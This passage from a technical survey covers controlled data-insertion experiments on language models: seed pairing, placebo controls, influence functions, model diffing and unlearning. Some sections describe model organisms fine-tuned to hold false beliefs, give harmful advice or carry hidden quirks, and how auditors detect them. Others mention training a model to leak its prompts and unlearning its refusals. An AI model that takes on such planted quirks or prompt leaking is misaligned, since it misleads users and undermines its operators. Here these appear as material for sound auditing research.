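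Wei and colleagues placed each inserted text between two documents in an existing row and trimmed the row to its original length. The other rows did not change, just as with replacement. On the smaller corpus, the insertions made up 0.08% of the tokens, but an average batch contained 17 insertions. The standard model and the one with insertions therefore begin to differ almost immediately, when training is most sensitive to small changes.

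To test the effect of timing, six more models with one billion weights each received the inserted text during only one half or one quarter of training. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model no longer showed signs of having memorized it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of it than when the same insertions were spread over the whole run. Across checkpoints, memorization rose during the insertions and faded afterwards, even for texts that had appeared 256 times.

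Wei and colleagues conclude that placing sensitive text early in training reduces the risk that a model memorizes it. In the OLMo 2 experiment, early placement did not reduce that risk. Differences in the learning-rate schedules probably explain much of the disagreement. OLMo 2's rate fell to zero during mid-training, so late documents had little effect. Hubble's rate was still about a quarter of its peak at the start of the last quarter of training and never fell below a tenth of its peak, so late text could still have a substantial effect, with little training left to erase it. The experiments also differ in length, repetition and measures of memorization, so the schedule may not be the only reason.

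Longer training, like early placement, reduced memorization. With the same insertions, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion, because the inserted text made up a smaller share of the corpus. The larger models memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones.

Wei and colleagues list one Hubble run for each condition, and their description of the training setup does not say whether a standard model and its counterpart start from the same weights. A difference between two Hubble models could therefore include seed noise of unknown size. Such noise matters little for the timing result, where the differences were large, but it could matter for small differences between individual models.

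Comparisons within one model avoid the problem. Copy numbers were drawn at random, so for most types of text, the texts with zero copies serve as a control group within each model, in place of held-out partners. Three extra models partly substitute for repeated runs. Wei and colleagues trained each with only one of the three categories of inserted text (copyright, privacy and test questions), and each behaved like the full model on its own category.

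Hubble also contains several examples of spillover. Models trained with inserted biographies gave a higher likelihood than the standard models did to biographies that had not been inserted, probably because all the biographies followed the same template. But on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, training on some of the questions lowered the models' accuracy on the rest.

The questions with zero copies failed as a control group in ELLie, a test about sentences with omitted words. The standard models answered almost none of the questions correctly, while the models with insertions answered more than half correctly, even among questions with zero copies. Wei and colleagues found that many ELLie questions begin with the same sentence. The random draw had put some of these related questions into training and left others out, so the models had seen part of the text in the zero-copy questions.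 Related questions need to be grouped before the draw, so that each group is inserted or left out as a whole.

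## Separating the effect of inserted data from amplified noise

When a model with inserted documents has a lower loss on some text than its twin, we can write the improvement as a sum:

improvement = c + g + b + r

Here c is the content effect and g is the general shift towards similar text. The other two terms make up the amplified disturbance. The drift b is the average change across seeds that any insertion would cause, like the drift Speck and Shepard found on a passage their models had never seen. The remainder r is random and varies with the seed and the inserted text.

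### What each control removes

| Control | What cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Twin | How hard the text is for both models | c + g + b + r |
| Placebo insertion | b, and also g if the placebo is the same kind of text | c, and the difference between two random disturbances |
| Held-out partner | The average of g, and b if it affects both texts equally | c, the uneven part of g, and r |
| Repeated seeds | r, gradually, as the number of seeds grows | c + g + b |

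The lighthouse example from the first section shows how these controls combine. The team has one model trained on the lighthouse articles and another trained on pages of a tax manual. Suppose their losses fall below the twin's by these amounts, in nats per token:

| Inserted text | Varn Point sentence | Article on another lighthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse articles | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Tax manual | 0.03 | 0.02 |
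| Difference | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Subtracting the tax manual's row removes the drift that both insertions caused. Subtracting the second column from the first then removes the general shift towards lighthouse articles. This leaves 0.01 nats for the content effect, a sixth of the original 0.06. The twin's losses cancel in this calculation, so the team didn't need a twin for it, although they would need the twin's weights to measure a loss barrier.

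Each subtraction also adds noise. The estimate of 0.01 combines four losses, and if each has an independent random part with a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02. Reducing r requires repetition, because better controls reduce only systematic errors.

A good placebo enters at the same step and position as the real text, displaces the same row, and changes the gradient by about as much. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, each of the two prose passages changed the batch gradient by 2.2% of its size, and the two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.945. The random characters changed it by 2.5%, and that change had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to the one from the invented passage. Random characters are a reasonable placebo for the disturbance, but a comparison against them would still include any shift towards prose biographies.

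The two prose passages are better placebos for each other, and using them this way gives two estimates from two runs. The comparison also cancels the effect of anything both passages teach. Both describe a musician who auditioned at Abbey Road and later went bankrupt, so a model that learned only this pattern would show no gain.

Using a placebo also avoids noise from the displaced text. At the insertion step, before any weights differed, the batch loss with the invented passage exceeded the twin's by 0.00024 nats on average. This difference had a standard deviation of about 0.0009 across seeds, because the passage replaced a different row of web text at each seed. The difference in batch loss between the two prose passages had a standard deviation of about 0.00004.

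### When pairing by seed helps

Let A and B be measurements on two models with the same seed. If both have variance σ² across seeds and their correlation is ρ, their covariance is ρσ², so

Var(A − B) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With unrelated seeds, the variance would be 2σ². Pairing therefore multiplies the number of seeds needed for a given precision by 1 − ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Seeds needed, relative to unpaired runs |
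|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.73σ | 1.5 times as many |
| 0 | 1.41σ | The same |
| 0.5 | 1.00σ | Half |
| 0.9 | 0.45σ | A tenth |
| 0.99 | 0.14σ | A hundredth |

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for an economic simulation. Reusing seeds reduced variance when outcomes were positively correlated and made no difference when they were uncorrelated.

A paired test also has a small disadvantage when there are few seeds, because it estimates the variance from fewer independent numbers. With three seeds, a paired difference must exceed 4.30 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 2.78 for an unpaired difference. With eight seeds, the thresholds are 2.36 and 2.14.

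Pairing works perfectly while the models are identical, before the insertion, and less well as they separate afterward. We can estimate this decline from Speck and Shepard's test statistics. Between fifty steps after the insertion and the end of training, the standard deviation of the gain across seeds rose from about 0.009 to 0.022 nats for the invented passage and from 0.011 to 0.069 nats for the true passage. Much of the difficulty in detecting a late effect therefore comes from increased noise, in addition to any fading of the effect itself.

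### Two cases with very different correlations

In the registered GPT-2 comparison, the barriers between models and their twins had standard deviations of 0.0161 for the true or invented passage with the smaller spread and 0.0236 for the other. If the two sets of barriers were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of

√(0.0161² + 0.0236²) = 0.0286

The measured value was 0.0277, which gives the correlation of about 0.06 mentioned earlier. A seed with a high barrier for one passage did not tend to have a high barrier for the other.

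Models with the same seed were still alike in one respect, since the barriers between them were far lower than the barriers between models with different seeds. The correlation describes one measurement, and another measurement on the same models could have a much higher one. The estimate is also very rough because it comes from only eight seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.7.

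Pairing was much more effective when Wang and Liu (2026), in *Memory as a Cache*, compared a standard transformer with a new architecture that encodes text in separate blocks. They trained both at about 160 million weights with three seeds and measured perplexity on held-out text:

| Seed | Transformer | New architecture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.696 | 27.118 | 0.422 |
| 1 | 26.248 | 26.712 | 0.464 |
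| 2 | 26.592 | 27.040 | 0.448 |
| Standard deviation | 0.234 | 0.215 | 0.021 |

If the results within each pair had been independent, the standard deviation of the difference would have been 0.318, 15 times the measured value. The paired difference is 36 standard errors from zero, while an unpaired test on the same numbers gives only 2.4, which is not significant with three seeds.

In Wang and Liu's experiment, the shared data order may explain this, but so may the test text, because the seed also selects the half-million held-out tokens used for testing. If one sample is harder than another, both perplexities rise together even if data order has no effect. The transformer's standard deviation of 0.234 in perplexity corresponds to about 0.009 nats. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of around 3 nats, random sampling alone would contribute at least 0.004 nats, and more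 if losses within a document are correlated. Scoring every model on the same text would separate the two causes. Speck and Shepard used the same text at every seed, so their results had no sampling noise of this kind for pairing to remove.

Three seeds are also too few to show how much pairing helps in general. When Wang and Liu trained the same two architectures without warmup, the difference had a standard deviation of 0.096, about a quarter of the 0.405 expected from independent results. They compared different architectures, which cannot share all their initial weights, so the correlation may not be the same for runs that differ only in their data.

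The choice of test examples can also make some seeds look better than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 94.42% accuracy, with some seeds above 95%. But after 64 passes through the training data, the network that scored best on one part of the test set was only average on the other, so its advantage had depended on particular images. A difference between paired models on one set of questions may likewise disappear on another set of the same kind.

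### The smallest effect a design can detect

For a paired test with n seeds, a good approximation to the minimum detectable effect is

MDE ≈ [t(0.975) + t(0.80)] · s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, and each t is a percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The first term sets the threshold for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The second term places the true effect far enough above that threshold for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

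For the GPT-2 barriers, s is 0.0276 and n is 8, so

MDE ≈ (2.36 + 0.90) · 0.0276 / √8 = 0.032

This agrees with the exact calculation by Speck and Shepard. Halving the minimum detectable effect would take about 25 seeds. Each seed needs three runs for this comparison (one with each of the two passages, plus a twin), so the experiment would require about 75 runs of 9.8 hours each. Detecting a true difference as small as the observed 0.0068 would take about 130 seeds. A correlation of 0.9 would have helped much more, lowering the minimum detectable effect to 0.013 with the original eight seeds.

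We can also solve the formula for the number of pairs. When n is not very small, normal percentiles can replace those of the t distribution. With d as the average difference divided by its standard deviation,

n ≈ [(z(0.95) + z(0.80)) / d]²

The 0.95 makes this a one-sided test, which is appropriate if only a positive effect would count as evidence of training. For the OLMo 2 documents, d is 0.71, which gives

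n ≈ [(1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71]² = 12.3

Rounding up gives the 13 matched pairs that Banaei and colleagues report. When they repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test succeeded in 81% of draws. A two-sided test would need 16 pairs. The approximation slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed when samples are very small. For example, with the score adjusted for token noise, d is 1.04 and the formula gives 6 pairs, but resampling showed that the test needs 7.

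Increasing n in the GPT-2 calculation requires more training runs, but in the OLMo 2 calculation n is the number of document pairs in a single run, so using thousands of pairs takes little more compute than using a few dozen.

### Many documents in one run

Inserting many randomly chosen documents into one run can replace some repeated runs, but not all. To see which, suppose the effect of inserting a document varies between seeds, between documents, and between particular combinations of the two. The average over S seeds and N documents then has variance

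σ²(seed)/S + σ²(document)/N + σ²(combination)/(S · N)

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a similar breakdown for reinforcement-learning agents in a grid world, with maps in place of documents. Two architectures share the same 30 seeds and maps. If the conclusion concerns only those maps, their difficulty is common to both architectures and cancels in the comparison. A claim about new maps must also account for chance in which maps the experimenters chose.

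With one run, S equals 1, and adding documents reduces the second and third terms but not the first. Banaei and colleagues report a standard error of 0.0004 nats for their average effect of 0.0221. If, for illustration, the average effect varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.003, the standard error for the average over all seeds would be about 0.003, more than seven times the reported one, and a million more documents would barely reduce it.

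Nobody has measured this variation for the OLMo 2 experiment. The comparison with a second seed replaced only the twin and kept the same model with the inserted documents, so it does not measure the variation. Estimating it would require using a different seed to train another model on the inserted documents.

Because of the coin flips, the experiment's result is still valid for the model Banaei and colleagues trained. Averaging over documents also prevents one unusually memorable text from determining that result.

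Randomizing documents does not help when the outcome has only one value per run. For example, a model has one benchmark score on a fixed set of questions, one overall refusal rate and one barrier between it and its twin. To measure how inserted text affects these outcomes, an experimenter still needs runs with and without the text, and several seeds if the conclusion is meant to hold for the training recipe.

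The documents in a single run can also affect one another, as the spillover in the OLMo 2 experiment showed. Comparing inserted with held-out documents does not reveal changes that both share.

### Many experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk extended the idea by running ten experiments in the same model. They retrained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, replacing 1.8% of the tokens with material for the experiments. This material included fictional knowledge, mathematics problems, answers to benchmark questions and text that taught the model to leak its prompts. They compared all ten experiments with the original OLMo 2 1B run, which had the same initialization and, apart from the replaced tokens, the same batches.

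This works if the experiments do not interfere with each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk define independence by comparing the outcome of experiment i when it runs alone with its outcome when any set T of other experiments runs too:

Y(i alone) has the same distribution as Y(i together with T)

If this holds for every set T, we can estimate the effect of each experiment alone by subtracting the outcome of a run with no experiments from the outcome of the combined run.

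The researchers could not train a separate full run for every combination of experiments, so they used short continuations to test whether one experiment changes another's result. They took a checkpoint of the original model after 210 billion tokens, trained it for a few steps with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. Repeating this for each experiment gives a table with one row per inserted material and one column per outcome. A large entry off the diagonal means that one experiment changes another's result.

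The test can detect such interference. When the test was applied to benchmark questions, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. In the ten experiments, the off-diagonal entries were small and not statistically significant.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also inserted material from all ten experiments at once and got smaller effects than when they inserted each alone. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning everything in a short continuation, and count the comparison as further evidence that the experiments are independent. But by their own definition, an effect that shrinks when other experiments are present is a form of dependence. This may be less of a problem in the full run, where the material was more spread out, but the short test cannot confirm that. They also consider the test unsuitable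 for one of the ten, an experiment on reciting text word for word.

The combined run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, which is evidence that the other experiments in the run did not overwhelm the ones that replicated. Its final validation loss was only 0.0012 nats above the original model's, although similar average losses do not rule out interference on specific questions.

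In one of the ten experiments, a program measured how well the model knew some fictional facts every 1,000 steps and changed the number of texts about them in the next stretch of data. If another experiment altered that measurement, it would also alter the later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats this kind of feedback as part of the effect to be measured, because changing one training example can change which examples come next. A comparison that holds later data fixed would leave out this feedback.

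### Influence functions and leave-one-out retraining

Retraining a model without each document in turn is usually too expensive. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes influence functions as a cheaper alternative, which estimates how the finished weights would respond to a tiny change in one example's weight in the loss. For removing an example z from N training examples, the estimate is

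θ(without z) − θ ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, both evaluated at the final weights.

The method works well when the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. Suppose we fit one number w to the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, with half the squared distance as the loss. The best fit is their mean, 3. At that point H is 1 and the gradient for the value 6 is −3, so the formula predicts that removing 6 would lower w by 0.75, to 2.25. Retraining without 6 gives w = 2. The relative error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

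Neural networks do not meet these conditions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that they can have many solutions, that training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and that H may have no inverse. The usual remedy is to replace H with a version that has no negative curvature and add a *damping* term λ, which ensures that the inverse exists and is stable.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the resulting estimates with actual leave-one-out retraining. The two often agreed poorly in neural networks. The estimates agreed much better with another quantity, the *proximal Bregman response function*. For removing z, it is the set of weights θ that minimizes

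(average change in outputs on the training data) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖² − (1/N) · ℓ(z; θ)

where θₛ is the finished model's weights and a measure called a Bregman divergence gives the size of each change in the outputs. As Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain, this adjusts the loss on one example while penalizing changes in the weights and in the model's outputs.

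The calculation therefore starts from the finished model and considers only small changes to it, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts before the document appeared and lets every later step change the result. Influence functions can capture the content effect and the general shift, but they leave out most of the amplified disturbance because there is no further training to amplify it.

They also do not account for when a document appeared in training. Two documents with the same gradient at the finished weights get the same score, even if one came at the start and its effect has since faded. Influence functions can still find related or mislabelled examples, one of the uses Bae and colleagues give. But an influence score and a paired run estimate different quantities, so a disagreement between them does not by itself show that either is wrong.

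### Attribution over many runs

Some newer methods include training randomness in the quantity they estimate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting how a change in the dataset alters the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. A document might then count as influential if it changes the average output or the spread of outputs. They also show that influence functions arise in this setting as a limit of *unrolled differentiation*, which follows a small change in the data through each training step. Their derivation does not require a convex loss, so it justifies influence functions without the classical assumptions.

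*f-INE* compares the distribution of results from training with an example to the distribution from training without it, and measures the example's influence by how easily a hypothesis test can tell the two apart. An example whose effect is small compared with the variation between runs therefore gets a low score, even if one pair of runs shows a large difference.

Both approaches work well for choosing data for future training, because the next run will have its own random choices. But an average over many seeds still contains b and g, so attributing it to a document's content requires a placebo or a matched text.

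### The case for the single-run counterfactual

Suppose a company has released one model, and an author wants to know whether it would have recited a passage if her book had been left out of the training data. The relevant comparison is with the same run without the book, not with the average behaviour of a thousand models that the company never trained. If the model from that run would not have recited the passage, the book made a difference.

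The same applies to someone investigating an unusual behaviour in a particular model. A document may have caused the behaviour at one seed even if it would do nothing at most others. Averaging over seeds would hide the cause, but an exact twin could reveal it. Repeating the comparison at other seeds would then show that the document does not usually have this effect, which is useful to know but does not contradict the finding.

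"The same run without the book" describes more than one possible run, because something has to take the book's place in the batch. If training amplifies small changes, two harmless replacements may produce different comparison runs, and the passage might appear in one but not the other. The single-run effect is exact for a stated replacement, but it may depend heavily on which replacement is chosen.

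An experimenter can check this without changing the seed by training several twins from the checkpoint just before the insertion, each with a different unrelated text in place of the book. If none of the twins shows the behaviour, it probably depends on something in the book. If some do, the book was not necessary for it, and the result of any one comparison depends partly on which text replaced the book. Each extra twin only has to be trained from the insertion onward, so the check takes much less compute for documents inserted late in a run.

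## Reading weight and activation differences between paired models

Interpretability researchers compare the weights and activations of paired models to learn where a model stores a fact, which internal features are new, and which *circuit* (a group of components that work together on a task) has changed. All three questions are about the content effect, but if the two runs diverge early, most of the difference between their weights may come from the amplified disturbance instead.

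*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) located facts that a model learned in fine-tuning by swapping chosen weights between the fine-tuned model and the original, then testing which swaps transferred the new facts. It found two routes by which the model retrieves such a fact. In a sentence like "The Varn Point lighthouse was built in", the first route would add information about the lighthouse while the model processes its name, and the second would retrieve the year at the last word before the answer. The second route relied partly on the feedforward networks in the final layers, which process each position in the text separately.

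### Why subtraction needs shared coordinates

The experimenters could swap weights because the fine-tuned model had started as a copy of the original, so each weight still had much the same role in both. Swapping or subtracting weights makes little sense for models without a common starting point.

Suppose two models each represent a word with two numbers, and "lighthouse" gives (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. If the later layers of each model read the right position, the two models behave identically. Subtracting their activations nevertheless gives (1, −1), which looks like a large change. More generally, if model B's activations are a rotated copy of model A's, so that h_B = Q · h_A, then

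h_B − h_A = (Q − I) · h_A

This difference comes entirely from the mismatch in coordinates. Models from different seeds have this problem in addition to reordered neurons.

A common initialization only partly preserves the coordinates. The cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.96 between Speck and Shepard's models and their twins imply that activations of equal length differ by 0.28 to 0.60 times that length. Subtracting such activations is meaningful, but the difference is substantial even though the runs differed in only one row of text.

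A *crosscoder* avoids subtraction. It is a small network that learns one list of features for both models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model:

h_A(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · aⱼ

h_B(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · bⱼ

Here fⱼ(x) is how strongly feature j is active on text x. If bⱼ is close to zero and aⱼ is not, the feature exists only in model A. The directions aⱼ and bⱼ are learned separately, so the two models don't need to share coordinates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two language models from different companies, using 100 million pairs of activations on matching tokens. The paper checks relevant features by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations and observing how its output changes.

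Crosscoders can miss small changes because they learn the features that best reconstruct the activations as a whole. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version that reserves some features for differences between the models. In tests on ten model organisms made by narrow fine-tuning, it found a relevant feature in all ten, while an earlier design succeeded on six. A few documents inserted into pretraining would probably leave a weaker signal than any of these fine-tuning runs.

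### Components that move under any insertion

Even with shared coordinates, a component that changed may not store anything from the inserted text. Training may have amplified the disturbance, and inserting random characters might have changed the same component just as much. Conversely, a component could store the fact after only a small change to its weights.

Subtracting a placebo model's weights instead of the twin's does not solve the problem, because the difference still contains two separate disturbances as well as the content effect.

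An intervention distinguishes the cases. If a component stores the fact, replacing it should change the model's answers to questions about that fact and leave its other answers unchanged.

### A test for one invented fact

Suppose the lighthouse team wants to know where its model stores the year in which the Varn Point lighthouse was built. At each of eight seeds, it trains four models:

- one on articles that give the year as 1874
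- one on the same articles with the year changed to 1891
- one on pages of the tax manual, as a placebo
- a twin with no insertion

The team measures recall as the log-probability of "1874" minus that of "1891" after "The Varn Point lighthouse was built in". The 1874 model scores 2.0, the 1891 model −2.0, and the placebo model about zero. (If the first two models had scored about zero as well, there would be no recall to explain, and the team could stop here.)

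The team then takes the 1874 model and replaces the feedforward weights of one layer with those of the placebo model from the same seed. As a control, it also asks for the years of real buildings that all four models read about in the shared text. The original model gets 60% of these right. These are the invented results for three layers, averaged over seeds:

| Layer | Distance from twin, 1874 model | Distance from twin, placebo | Recall after replacement | Real buildings correct |
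|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 31 | 1.9 | 60% |
| 9 | 22 | 22 | 0.4 | 59% |
| 11 | 35 | 34 | 0.5 | 22% |

Replacing layer 9 removes most of the recall of the lighthouse's year and leaves the other dates intact. Choosing a layer by distance alone would have missed this, because layer 9 moved the least of the three. Layer 11 moved the most, but it moved almost as far in the placebo model. Replacing it damages the recall of dates in general, so the test gives no reason to think that it stores this particular year. Layer 4 also moved a long way, but replacing it has almost no effect.

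Layer 9 might still only pass on information stored elsewhere. To test this, the team puts layer 9 from the 1891 model into the 1874 model. Damage alone would pull the recall score towards zero but should not make the model favour 1891. If the score falls to −1.2, the information about the year has moved with the layer.

Repeating the test at other seeds shows whether the result depends on one training run. The team can compare layers by number across seeds, but it has to search for individual neurons again at each seed because their order differs. The largest effect among thousands of neurons will be partly luck, so the team should choose the component with one set of questions and test it with differently worded ones.

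The test can also miss a fact that the model recalls well. If several layers each hold enough information to produce the year, replacing one of them changes little, so the team would have to replace them in groups. A claim about how models store facts in general would require testing several invented facts.

### Facts stored in known places

Localization methods are hard to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking one method against another is circular, because it shows only whether the two agree.

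Boglioni's team therefore chose the locations in advance. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal profiles. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a profile could update only its group's weights, while ordinary text updated all of them.

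The team could not identify the locations from the finished weights. A classifier they trained to detect effects of the restricted updates did only slightly better than random guessing, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.485 compared with 0.438.

The team then tried to remove the profiles in three of the groups with unlearning methods. To check whether a method changed the right weights, they computed an AUC for how well its changes distinguished those groups' weights from all others. One way of scoring change subtracted the change the same method made to a control model with no facts in the chosen weights. In the smaller model, the best of three leading methods reached an AUC of 0.515 for email addresses, barely better than chance. A simple method that was given the correct locations reached 0.915.

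These models can show whether a method finds a fact in a known place, but not whether ordinary training puts facts in one place. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories may not be very localized in ordinary models. Other evidence is mixed. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the assumption that changing specific weights can effectively remove unwanted knowledge, and concluded that it does not hold. But *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that deleting certain vectors of weights removed the associated concepts from two open models, and that existing unlearning methods hardly changed those vectors. Localization may work for some kinds of knowledge and not others, so each claim that knowledge is localized needs to be tested with its own intervention.

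### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that differences are much easier to read after narrow fine-tuning. They studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights, trained to hold false beliefs, give harmful advice or show other quirks.

The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the quirk. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in activations in the middle layer:

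δⱼ = average over texts of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each text and keeps whatever the fine-tuning added across all of them. To interpret the average, the researchers converted δⱼ into a list of related tokens. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δⱼ. One model had learned false facts about baking. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

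They then gave these readings to an AI agent, which could also try up to five prompts on both models. The agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. An agent without the readings identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Other language models graded the answers, which adds some noise, but the gap is large.

To test whether δ affected the models' predictions, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation that lay along δ with the original model's value. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning text in all three models they tested. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them, so the bias had been making their predictions worse on that text. As a control, they repeated the replacement along directions given by differences between pairs of the original model's activations, because a purely random direction might have no effect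 on any model. These control directions mostly had little effect.

The bias seems to be overfitting. Every fine-tuning document concerned the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by favoring that subject on every input. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text discourages this, because the bias raises the loss on that text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers, the agents could no longer reliably identify anything more specific than the general subject.

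Mixing also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, and part of its trace may have disappeared for that reason. The other two models kept more of the false facts. Chat training on many subjects left little or no trace.

### Why a few documents in pretraining are harder to read

Narrow fine-tuning pushes the model in a similar direction with every document. If each document adds a shared change and an unrelated change of its own, then after n documents the total shared change has grown in proportion to n, but the total unrelated change only in proportion to √n. After 10,000 documents, the shared total would be ten times as large as the unrelated total, even if each document's shared change were only one tenth as large as its unrelated one.

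Documents inserted during pretraining rarely have this advantage. In the most diluted mixture Minder and colleagues tested, a third of the training samples were still about the false facts, yet steering was close to its baseline. The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted covered many subjects and made up 0.135% of the tokens in their training stage, a share about 250 times smaller.

A model trained on such a mixture can still learn a fact, but training does little to make it activate that fact on unrelated text. Someone looking for the fact about the Varn Point lighthouse in a pair of pretrained models should therefore compare their activations on sentences about the lighthouse, because averages over random web pages would mostly measure other changes.

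The background difference is also larger than in fine-tuning, which usually leaves a model close to its original. After an early insertion, the amplified disturbance has thousands of steps to spread through the weights. Averaging over texts may not remove it, because it too may shift activations by a constant amount. Comparing the average difference with the one from a placebo model would show how much of the difference depends on the inserted content.

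These problems help explain why Szablewski and colleagues often found it harder to interpret quirks trained into a model by repeating an original training stage with altered data. Narrowly fine-tuned models are an unusually easy test for an interpretation method.

### A retrained model as the standard for unlearning

Unlearning researchers also compare models, but they want to know whether a difference has disappeared. They usually compare against a model retrained without the documents to be forgotten, which is only one draw from the distribution of models that such retraining could produce.

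Distance in weights is thus a poor measure of whether unlearning has succeeded. Speck and Shepard compared models that had trained on an inserted passage with twins that had not. The distance between a model and its twin was less than half the distance between twins from different seeds. A model that had trained on the passage would therefore look better "unlearned", judged by its distance from one twin, than another twin that never received the passage. Speck and Shepard also warn against using weight distance to verify unlearning because it changes when a model moves within a basin, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

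Zhao and colleagues use a formal definition that compares distributions. Let μ be the distribution of retrained models and ν the distribution of unlearned ones. Unlearning succeeds to within ε and δ if, for every set B of possible models,

μ(B) ≤ e^ε · ν(B) + δ and ν(B) ≤ e^ε · μ(B) + δ

For example, let B be all models that give the right year for the lighthouse, and suppose that 2% of retrained models give it by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, at most 3.2% of unlearned models may give the right year. Testing a single unlearned model can't establish that this limit holds, and for most practical methods nobody can prove useful values of ε and δ.

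### Why local unlearning cannot match retraining in general

Many unlearning methods for language models are *local*, meaning they use only gradients on the documents to be forgotten. The simplest is *gradient ascent*, which changes the weights to raise the loss on those documents. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that local methods cannot reliably match retraining when a model has been through several training stages.

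Their proof concerns linear regression. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, which leaves a small difference Δ between their weights. Both then unlearn the same examples. Ordinary training multiplies a small difference by (I − η · H) at each step, and gradient ascent reverses the sign:

Δ(t+1) = (I + η · H) · Δ(t)

In linear regression, H has no negative curvature, so no part of the difference between the models shrinks, and every part that affects predictions on the forgotten examples grows. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each such part grows by 10% per step and is 117 times larger after 50 steps. The models' predictions on new data eventually move apart exponentially, so at most one of them can stay close to a given retrained model.

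Giving each model its own target, retrained in its own order, doesn't fix the method, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating. A stronger objection to the result is that it applies only after enough steps, and long gradient ascent ruins language models anyway.

Yu and colleagues therefore also tested short unlearning runs on five Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and kept the other three in the same order. They then tried to remove the refusals with three local methods.

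This design gives all four versions the same target, because leaving out the refusal stage always leaves the same three stages in the same order. The results still differed widely. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 7.9 when the refusal stage had come first, and by 0.18 when it had come last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusal stage had come last. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by at least 20 percentage points between versions.

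The order of training also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model on two wordings of each unsafe answer, then had it unlearn one of them. The targeted wording became less likely under all six training orders, but the other wording did so under only two.

The experiments did not measure how far any of the four versions was from a retrained model, so they show that the four cannot all have matched it, but not which came closest. The argument also does not cover methods that use the remaining training data or prepare for unlearning during training.

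### Comparing behaviour with several retrained models

A behavioural test asks whether an unlearned model answers as retrained models do. The goal is not to get every question about the forgotten data wrong, because a retrained model can answer some of them from other knowledge. Zhao and colleagues measure success for image classifiers with

score = (1 − d_forget) · (1 − d_retain) · (1 − d_test)

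where each d is the absolute difference in accuracy from a retrained model, on the forgotten, remaining and test data. Suppose the retrained model gets 78% of the forgotten images right. An unlearned model with 70% on those images, and differences of 2 and 3 points on the other two sets, scores 0.87. A model that forgets too much and gets only 20% right scores 0.40 with the same other differences.

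Models with similar average accuracy can still disagree on individual examples, so it helps to retrain several models and compare them with each other as well as with the unlearned model. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers disagreed with each other on about 11% of images. If retrained models disagree at that rate, an unlearned model that disagrees with one of them on 11% of images may be as close to it as another retrained model would be.

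Studying rare behaviour requires many more models. If none of five retrained models recites a passage, the true share of such models that would recite it could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If none of 20 recites it, the limit falls to 14%, and if none of 59 does, it falls to 5%.

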